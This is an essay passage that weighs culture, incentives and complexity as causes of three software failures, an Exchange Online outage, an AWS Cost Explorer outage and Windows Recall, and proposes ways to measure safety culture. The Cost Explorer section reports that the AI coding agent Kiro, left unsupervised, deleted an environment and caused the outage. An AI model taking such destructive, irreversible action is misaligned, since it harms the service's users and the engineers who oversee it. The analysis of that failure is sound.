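| Incident | Culture | Incentives | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online outage, November 2026 | Engineers had seen similar overloads and come to accept them | Managers put off tests or spare capacity to meet other goals | Harmless conditions combined, and links between services spread the failure |
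| AWS Cost Explorer outage, December 2025 | Engineers had often let agents work unsupervised without harm | Engineers relied on Kiro because Amazon was promoting it | Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the deletion |
| Windows Recall, first version, 2024 | Reviewers had come to see weak protection of local data as normal | The launch date counted for more than the security memo | The weakness came from an interaction that ordinary tests would miss |

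The complexity explanation is strongest for the Exchange Online outage, in which a hidden defect, peak load, maintenance and diverted traffic coincided. The mechanism that moved traffic to healthy servers then overloaded them too, a problem with safety devices of the kind Perrow described. The cultural explanation rests on the similar outage in January, after which Microsoft promised to review its load thresholds. If engineers carried out that review and judged the remaining risk acceptable, Vaughan's theory would gain a lot of support, but the result is not public.

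As for incentives, *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* (Breck-McKye, 2026) quotes a former Microsoft engineer who wrote that the company rushed out its Azure cloud under "intense competitive pressure" and then relied on quick fixes. He wrote this months before the outage, and about Azure rather than the Exchange Online gateways. His account could also support any of the three explanations, because it describes commercial pressure, a habit of patching over problems and a system too complicated to understand. Stronger evidence would show that managers had turned down a proposal to separate the regions because they wanted to save time or money.

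Complexity is the weakest explanation for the Cost Explorer outage. Kiro had permission to delete the environment and, according to employees, did so, and one of them called the outage foreseeable. Incentives explain it better. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a memo from only weeks earlier that urged Amazon's engineers to use Kiro instead of outside tools. But the memo gave them no reason to work without a second person's approval. To judge the cultural explanation, it would help to know how often engineers had already let an agent work alone and seen nothing go wrong. Amazon could probably find out from its logs, but according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, it has released no data that would let outsiders analyse the causes of its incidents.

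Incentives are the most likely explanation for Recall's failure because of its launch date. Microsoft had tied the feature to new computers and planned to skip its usual preview, despite Nadella's memo on security. However, the memo and the rule tying executives' pay to security were only weeks old, so Recall is a poor test of whether that rule works. Culture is a strong alternative explanation, because two Microsoft engineers openly showed developers how to read the database. They were unlikely to do that if they were hiding a weakness, which suggests they didn't see one, as Vaughan's theory predicts of insiders. Complexity explains little, since a common piece of malware was enough to expose the fault.

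An internal review of Recall could distinguish between the two leading explanations, incentives and culture. The failure came from incentives if a reviewer objected and an executive overruled them to protect the launch, and from culture if the reviewers looked at the database and thought it was safe enough.

Culture, incentives and complexity can also contribute to the same failure. Pressure to release quickly leaves less time for tests and adds connections between services. When nothing goes wrong for a year, staff start to see that pace as normal. Vaughan thought that NASA's schedule had shaped what its engineers found acceptable, though she denied that managers had knowingly gambled. A firm doesn't have to settle which explanation is right before it acts, because barriers between regions and narrower permissions for agents limit the damage from a mistake whatever its cause.

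### Is culture only inferred from failure?

The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate after hackers had broken in. A sceptic could say that this explains nothing, because the break-in is itself the evidence that the culture was bad. If the hackers had failed, the same habits might have won Microsoft praise for its resilience.

The Board had other evidence, including avoidable errors and management decisions that preceded the attack. Vaughan has a similar defence, because she relied on documents that NASA's staff wrote before the launch, without knowing its outcome. But both investigations began after a disaster. A rival cloud firm that made the same errors might have been luckier, and nobody would have investigated it.

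Incentives and complexity, like culture, can be used to explain almost any failure after it happens. Large firms have so many targets that somebody can find one to fit whatever went wrong. The push for AI can explain why a Microsoft engineer ships quickly, and the security rule can explain why one delays. Almost any software outage also looks complex afterwards.

Researchers can test whether culture explains failures by measuring it before anything fails, in many teams, including those that never have a serious outage. Staff surveys can provide part of that measurement. In a 2007 paper listed by the University of Michigan, Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe published a validated scale that measures safety culture in hospital nursing units by what staff do. A software firm could ask its engineers whether colleagues discuss near misses and whether anyone listened to the last person who questioned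 a release date. Someone outside the firm should collect the answers, because people may not be frank with an employer that can identify them.

Even a good survey would need a long follow-up. Suppose a firm surveys 100 teams and tracks them for a year. The 50 teams with the lower scores have 20 serious outages in total, and the other 50 have 10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Teams that run the busiest services might have lower scores and more outages, so the firm would have to compare teams with similar workloads. It should count outages using automatic monitoring rather than the teams' own reports, since teams with good habits may report more of their mistakes.

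Records of refused releases would be more direct evidence. For each release, the firm could record the known faults, the reviewers' estimate of the risk, their decision and the name of anyone who overruled it. Drift would show up as reviewers repeatedly accepting the same fault under a steadily looser limit. If incentives were the problem, executives would overturn more refusals just before conferences and at the end of a sales quarter. If Perrow is right, teams with careful records would have the worst outages about as often as careless teams running equally complex services.
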